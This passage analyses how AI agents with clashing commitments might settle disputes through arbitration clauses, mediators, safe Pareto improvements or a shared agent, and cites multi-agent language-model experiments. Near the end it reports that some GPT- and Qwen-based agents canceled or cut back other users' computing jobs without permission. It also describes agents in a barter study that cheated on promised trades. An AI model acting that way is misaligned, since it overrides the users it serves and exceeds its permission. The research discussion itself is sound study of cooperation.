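### Adding an arbitration clause

Suppose A and B each add a clause to their commitments. Each still demands 60, but will accept a named arbitrator's award if the other's demand is incompatible with its own and the other's commitment contains the same clause. Applying the model of wage disputes to these agents is an inference, and experiments with real AI agents might turn out differently.

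Both agents believe that the arbitrator's ideal share for A follows a normal distribution with a mean of 50 and a standard deviation of 6. Under the final-offer rule, the equilibrium offers are about 2.5 standard deviations apart, or 15 units. Each agent asks for 57.5 units and leaves the other 42.5. Each wins half the time and averages 50 units. The loser gets more than four times what it would get from conflict, and a little more than it would get under Yudkowsky's rule.

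If the agents couldn't change their demands, each would have to submit 60 as its final offer. Each would then get either 60 or 40, and would still average 50. If arbitration cost each of them 1 unit, both would prefer any settlement that gave each between 49 and 51 to a hearing, so their commitments should allow them to settle first.

The clause is less attractive to an agent that expects the arbitrator to disagree with it. If the arbitrator's ideal share for A averaged 35, A would average 35 from arbitration and do better under Yudkowsky's rule. To accept the clause, A therefore needs to believe the arbitrator is likely to think A deserves at least 40.

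Language models may not make the equilibrium offers either. Albayaydh and Zhao ran an auction in which bidders do best by bidding honestly. One model almost always behaved as the theory predicts, while another hardly ever did. An agent that asks for 80 because it doesn't understand the final-offer rule will usually lose.

### Committing to the procedure

The clause works only if each agent commits to accepting any award. An agent that also sets a minimum share can do better for itself, but setting one restarts the race.

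| Commitment | A's average share | B's average share |
|---|---|---|
| Both demand 60, with no clause | 10 | 10 |
| Both accept any award | 50 | 50 |
| A refuses awards below 55, B accepts any | 55.5 | 44.5 |
| Both refuse awards below 55 | 10 | 10 |

In the third row, B can't gain by offering A less than 55, because if that offer won, A would refuse the award and both would get 10. B therefore offers 55, and A can safely ask for 61.5. Setting a minimum gains A 5.5 units at B's expense. B has the same incentive to set a minimum, but no award can give both agents 55.

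Low minimums do less harm. If both agents refused anything below 45, each would ask for 55, and both would accept any award. But each would then want to raise its own minimum before the other did, so the safest clause has no minimum.

### If the arbitrator could compromise

A conventional arbitrator who ignored the demands would suit these agents well. The award would average 50, with a standard deviation of 6, compared with 7.5 under the final-offer rule.

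The rules differ more if the arbitrator gives the demands some weight. Suppose B's demand stays at 60 and A raises its own from 60 to 80:

| How the arbitrator decides | A's average if it demands 60 | A's average if it demands 80 |
|---|---|---|
| Ignores the demands | 50 | 50 |
| Gives the midpoint one quarter of the weight | 50 | 52.5 |
| Splits the difference | 50 | 60 |
| Chooses the closer offer | 50 | 41.9 |

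Only the final-offer rule penalizes the larger demand. This answers part of DiGiovanni's worry about revocable commitments, because an agent that asks for 80 can't count on a better result when the demands clash. But the rule hardly penalizes a modest exaggeration. If A must submit 60 while B can choose its best reply, A's average falls only from 50 to 49.8.

People can't easily tell whether a human arbitrator is ignoring their demands. An AI arbitrator could decide on an award before it receives the agents' demands, and the agents might be able to verify that it did. If they can, conventional arbitration is the simpler choice.

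### Agents without the clause

The clause has to be in place before an agent makes its demand irrevocable. Suppose A has already committed to 60 without a clause. B must then either concede and get 40 or fight and get 10. If B always concedes, A gets 60 without the clause and only 50 on average with it, so nobody would include it.

Yudkowsky's rule suggests that B should refuse A's demand often enough to make leaving the clause out unprofitable. If B concedes 79 percent of the time and fights otherwise, A averages 49.5 and B averages 33.7. Both do worse than the 50 each would get from arbitration, so A has no reason to leave the clause out. But this deters A only if A expects B to follow this policy before committing. If A wrongly expects B to concede every time, A will leave the clause out and some fights will happen.

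### What happens after the award

In the example, the loser has little reason to start a fight, because it would give up 42.5 units for 10. It could still refuse the award and demand more, betting that the winner would rather give in than fight. A neutral party could prevent this by holding the disputed units until the arbitrator decides, but that is much easier with money than with a continuing joint project.

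An award is harder to enforce when one side is strong. If a fight would leave A with 45 units, A would be tempted to reject any award below that. The arbitrator could prevent a fight by awarding A at least 45 units, but would then be rewarding A for its strength, regardless of what either standard of fairness required.

Agents that lose in arbitration may also follow the ruling but put in less effort afterward. New Jersey police kept working after losing pay arbitration cases but solved fewer crimes. Similarly, an agent that loses a profit-sharing dispute might transfer the right number of units and then work less hard on the project.

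### Whether the clause raises demands

The clause reduces what agents lose when their demands clash, so it may encourage them to ask for more. Suppose A expects B to demand either 40 or 50, with equal probability. Without a clause, A is sure to get 50 if it demands 50. If it demands 60, it gets 60 half the time and 10 the other half, an average of 35.

Now suppose both agents have the clause and their demands serve as their final offers. If A demands 60 and B demands 50, A wins only about 20 percent of the time, but it gets 50 even when it loses. Demanding 60 was a bad gamble without the clause, but now it brings A an average of 56, so more cases will go to arbitration. This resembles the chilling effect among Ontario unions that couldn't strike.

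If every agent had the arbitration clause, more arbitration would only mean more fees. The greater danger is that A gets used to demanding 60 and then meets an agent that has committed to 50 without the clause, leading to a conflict that A would have avoided if arbitration didn't exist.

DiGiovanni discusses the same danger for other methods of softening conflict. One proposed safeguard is participation independence, which here means A's demand must be the same whether or not B has the clause. Then A can't raise its demand after seeing B's clause, and B loses nothing by including one. But A could still demand 60 from everybody because it expects most agents to have the clause.

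A stricter condition, foreknowledge independence, rules that out. A must demand what it would have demanded if it had known beforehand that B had no clause. In this example, that is 50. DiGiovanni isn't sure that the stricter condition is necessary. It seems worth having for arbitration because it protects agents that never agreed to the procedure. But it is hard to verify, since B would have to check what A would have done in a situation that never arose. One possible method is to have a separate program set the demand without any information about arbitration.

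### When both agents can simulate the arbitrator

An AI arbitrator might be a published model that both agents can run in advance. If it always gives the same answer to the same evidence, they can find out exactly what it would award. The final-offer and conventional rules then give the same result, as in the wage model. If the model would give A 47 units, the agents may as well settle at 47 without a hearing.

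The agents no longer face the risk that Stevens relied on to make people settle, but they also have much less reason to fight. The outcome now depends on the arbitrator's own standard of fairness, so whoever designs or selects the arbitrator in effect chooses the award. In the Bach and Stravinsky game, an arbitrator that maximizes the total payoff would choose Bach, while one that protects the worse-off player would choose Stravinsky.

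Designers already build standards of fairness into AI systems. *Conditional Graph Diffusion for Negotiation Support* (Singh, 2026) describes a system that recommends ways to divide items between two negotiators. It is designed to give both negotiators more than they would get by walking away, and to keep their benefits within 0.15 of each other on a scale from 0 to 1. The recommendations aren't binding, but an arbitrator making binding decisions would also need a limit like this, and an agent committed to rewarding contributions might object to keeping the benefits so nearly equal.

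Some uncertainty can remain even if both agents have a perfect copy of the arbitrator. When Wen and colleagues studied contested bets on Polymarket, they found that disputes usually arose from conflicting reports and evidence that emerged later. The wording of the rules didn't show which bets would be disputed. Two agents that sign a clause months before a dispute may likewise know the arbitrator's standard but not the facts of the case.

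### The race to choose the arbitrator

The main objection to the clause is that agents can still race to make commitments. Instead of committing to 60 units, each can commit to an arbitrator that shares its standard. If A accepts only arbitrators that reward money and B accepts only those that reward work, they have no arbitrator and are back in conflict.

The new race may be less dangerous, depending on how biased the available arbitrators are. Suppose each agent can either insist on its favorite arbitrator or remain flexible. If only one insists, its favorite decides. If neither insists, a neutral arbitrator gives each an average of 50. If both insist, each gets 10.

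| What each agent can insist on | Insisting pays if the other insists less than | Chance that both insist in equilibrium |
|---|---|---|
| A demand for 60 units, with no arbitrator | 25% of the time | 6% |
| An arbitrator that would give it 55 | 12.5% of the time | 1.6% |
| An arbitrator that would give it 70 | 50% of the time | 25% |

The last column assumes that each agent insists just often enough to leave the other indifferent between insisting and being flexible. With mildly biased arbitrators, an agent can gain only 5 units by insisting and risks losing 35, so clashes are rare. But if each agent can name an arbitrator that would give it 70, the clause is more dangerous than the original demands. A good clause should therefore restrict the choice of arbitrators before the agents start to disagree about whom to appoint.

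Agents can also fight over the arbitrator's mandate, meaning the questions it may decide and the evidence it may consider. In the example, even an unbiased arbitrator would rule for A if told to consider only financial contributions. A very broad mandate could invite baseless claims, because an agent that could bring any demand to arbitration and expect at least a small award would have a reason to claim part of everything other agents own. To prevent this, the arbitration clause would have to specify which resources the agents share.

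One response is to let the agents take turns striking names from a list of arbitrators. Suppose seven arbitrators would give A average shares of 44, 46, 48, 50, 52, 54 and 56. A strikes the lowest remaining figure each time and B strikes the highest, which leaves the arbitrator who would give A 50. This works well if the list is balanced. But if five of the seven would give A 60 and the other two would give A 50, the last one left would give A 60, so the agents would compete over who writes the list.

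Another method is for each agent to nominate an arbitrator and let a coin toss decide between them. Neither agent can block the process, but each has a reason to nominate the most biased arbitrator it can find. At worst, A's nominee would give A everything and B's would give A nothing. Each agent would still get half on average, and the risk of getting nothing would push cautious agents to settle beforehand. But agents that are indifferent to risk might go through with the toss, and one of them would end up with nothing. The coin toss is much safer if both nominees must come from a list that excludes extreme arbitrators.

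Agents could also choose the arbitrator before anyone knows who will benefit. If each owner is equally likely to end up supplying most of the money, neither gains from choosing an arbitrator that favors the larger contributor. Early commitment is useful here, although it is dangerous when agents commit to demands. Developers could help by giving all their agents the same default arbitration clause. Some agent protocols already have a field for naming a dispute procedure.

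This is the best of the three replies because it removes the motive for the fight, but it often won't be available. A large investment fund knows that it will usually supply the money, so its agent will favor arbitrators that reward financial contributions, even years before any particular dispute. Striking names from a balanced list is a reasonable fallback for such agents, though somebody both sides trust has to write the list. Arbitration can produce a complete settlement between agents that agree on only a little, but it can't do much for agents that agree on nothing.

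### Mediators that act for the agents

*Mediated Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2023) describes a game-theoretic mediator, which is quite different from a human one, as an additional participant that acts on behalf of every agent that authorizes it, while the others act for themselves. In the prisoner's dilemma, for example, the mediator could cooperate for both players if both authorize it, and defect if only one does. With Yudkowsky's payoffs, two players that authorize it get 3 each. If only one authorizes it, the other faces a mediator that defects and can get no more than 2, so both have a good reason to authorize it.

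A mediator can also work without punishing those who refuse to join. *Improving Social Welfare While Preserving Autonomy via a Pareto Mediator* (2021) gives the example of diners choosing restaurants. If one diner refuses to join, a punishing mediator sends all its clients to that diner's restaurant, which makes it crowded for everyone. A Pareto mediator changes its clients' choices only in ways that leave none of them worse off.

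Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *CoopEval*, let language models design their own mediators. Each model proposed one and voted for every proposal it approved of, and a random draw broke ties. If two agents each approve only their own proposal, the choice is a coin toss. The study tested six models in four games, scored from 0 if everyone defects to 1 if everyone cooperates. The average score was 0.07 without help, 0.70 with mediators and 0.80 with contracts that let players pay each other to cooperate. GPT-4o, the oldest model, scored only 0.24 with mediators.

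The results are encouraging, but these games have an obvious cooperative outcome. In the 100-unit dispute, a mediator acting for both agents would still have to divide the profit, and an agent committed to 60 wouldn't authorize a mediator that would give it only 50. The agents would have to choose the mediator's standard, just as they would an arbitrator's.

*Formal Mechanisms for Market Stability in Self-Interested Agent Societies* (Ng and Shen, 2026) compared a mediator with a judge. Eighteen agents based on the language model DeepSeek-V3 bartered goods for 200 rounds and could cheat by not handing over the goods they had promised. Other agents that always cheated gradually joined them. Honest agents accumulated an average of 1,556 points with the mediator, 852 with the judge, and 1,209 when they could only talk to each other.

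The judge's fees explain part of this. A victim paid 1 point to file a complaint and received 3 if it won, for a net gain of 2. A single unit of goods was worth 3 to an agent that could use it, so even a successful complaint might not cover the loss. A failed complaint brought a fine of 2 more points. Ng and Shen concluded that these costs discouraged complaints. The mediator was free and prevented cheating in any trade that both sides delegated to it.

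But Ng and Shen ran each condition only once, and honest agents did much worse with the judge even in the first 50 rounds, before any cheaters had joined. The judge also decided only whether someone had cheated, which is a different job from dividing profits. And agents bound by an arbitration clause couldn't avoid arbitration by not complaining. The experiment still suggests that the clause should keep fees low.

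### Improvements that need no shared standard

Unlike mediation and arbitration, a safe Pareto improvement doesn't require a standard for dividing the gains. Oesterheld and Conitzer introduced the idea in *Safe Pareto Improvements for Delegated Game Playing*, for people who send representatives to play a game for them. They asked whether these people could give instructions that would be better for everyone than telling the representatives to do their best. DiGiovanni defines it more broadly, as a change to how agents bargain that makes all of them better off regardless of their original strategies.

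Two agents could bargain as they otherwise would, but agree that if talks fail, they will simulate a war and accept its result instead of fighting a real one. DiGiovanni mentions single combat between champions as a historical precedent. Neither agent has to change its demand or its idea of fairness.

DiGiovanni and colleagues had earlier given conditions under which agents would each choose an improvement that leaves every agent at least as well off as if it had fully conceded. In the 100-unit dispute, each would get at least 40, about the same as under Yudkowsky's rule. Arbitration gives them an average of 50 each because it also divides the last 20 units.

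Those 20 units also make arbitration risky. If the fallback gives A exactly 40, A gets no more by insisting on 60 than by conceding. With arbitration, A averages 50 by insisting and gets only 40 by conceding. The clause therefore avoids waste but encourages more agents to insist. Arbitration is better if agents can verify that nobody has raised its demands because of the clause. Otherwise, wasting 20 units in a few disputes may be better than having many more disputes.

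Safe Pareto improvements face a similar regress, because agents may insist on different improvements. DiGiovanni also acknowledges that the existing proofs rely on strong assumptions, namely that the agents commit independently, can verify how each other's commitments would have responded to different ones, and don't expect others to punish them for taking part. An arbitration clause needs some of the same verification, as well as an arbitrator that both agents trust.

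### One agent for everyone

Owners whose separate agents cause trouble could share one agent instead. Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen (2026), in *Worse Together*, tested this with up to five language models in 77 scenarios where several users wanted more of something than was available. In one setting, researchers shared a computing budget. In others, programmers needed to merge their code before a deadline, patients needed urgent appointments at a full clinic, and groups placed a joint food order or booked a trip. Either one agent served all the users, or each user had a separate agent that could message the others. The table gives the results for two Claude models.

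| Setting and measure | Model | One shared agent | Separate agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computing budget, share of the best possible value | Opus 5 | 64% | 30% |
| | Sonnet 5 | 32% | 12% |
| Merging code, share of the best possible value | Opus 5 | 92% | 81% |
| | Sonnet 5 | 93% | 78% |
| Clinic, patients successfully scheduled | Opus 5 | 84% | 71% |
| | Sonnet 5 | 74% | 65% |

In the group orders and bookings, the shared agent honored one user's special request about twice as often as the separate agents did.

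These agents hadn't committed to incompatible standards of fairness, and many of their failures were more ordinary. In larger teams competing for the computing budget, most agents never acted. Some agents based on GPT and Qwen models canceled or cut back other users' jobs without permission several times per run, though Opus 5 never did.

The failures in group orders look more like a commitment race. In 94 to 99 percent of cases, someone had sent the special request to the agent that placed the order, but that agent had the message in view when ordering only 47 to 67 percent of the time. Paliskara and colleagues reran failed cases and blocked the order until the agent had read its messages. The request then succeeded in 73 percent of cases for Opus 5, compared with 46 percent without the block, and in 62 percent for Sonnet 5, compared with 30 percent.

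A platform could refuse to register an agent's commitment until that agent had read everyone else's. This would prevent two AIs from unknowingly committing to demand 60 percent each, but it would also give the advantage to whichever agent registered first.

Separate agents can outperform a shared one if they follow the same procedure. When every agent in the clinic received better instructions for booking urgent patients, the success rate rose to 95 percent for Opus 5 and 92 percent for Sonnet 5, well above the shared agent's results without those instructions. The researchers could give every agent the same instructions because they controlled all of them, but rival companies don't have that control over each other's agents.

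Sharing an agent still raises the question of fairness. In the computing test, Paliskara and colleagues scored the result by the total value of the finished jobs, so an agent could score well by dropping one user's jobs entirely. A user who believed in equal shares might have preferred the separate agents, even if they produced less total value.
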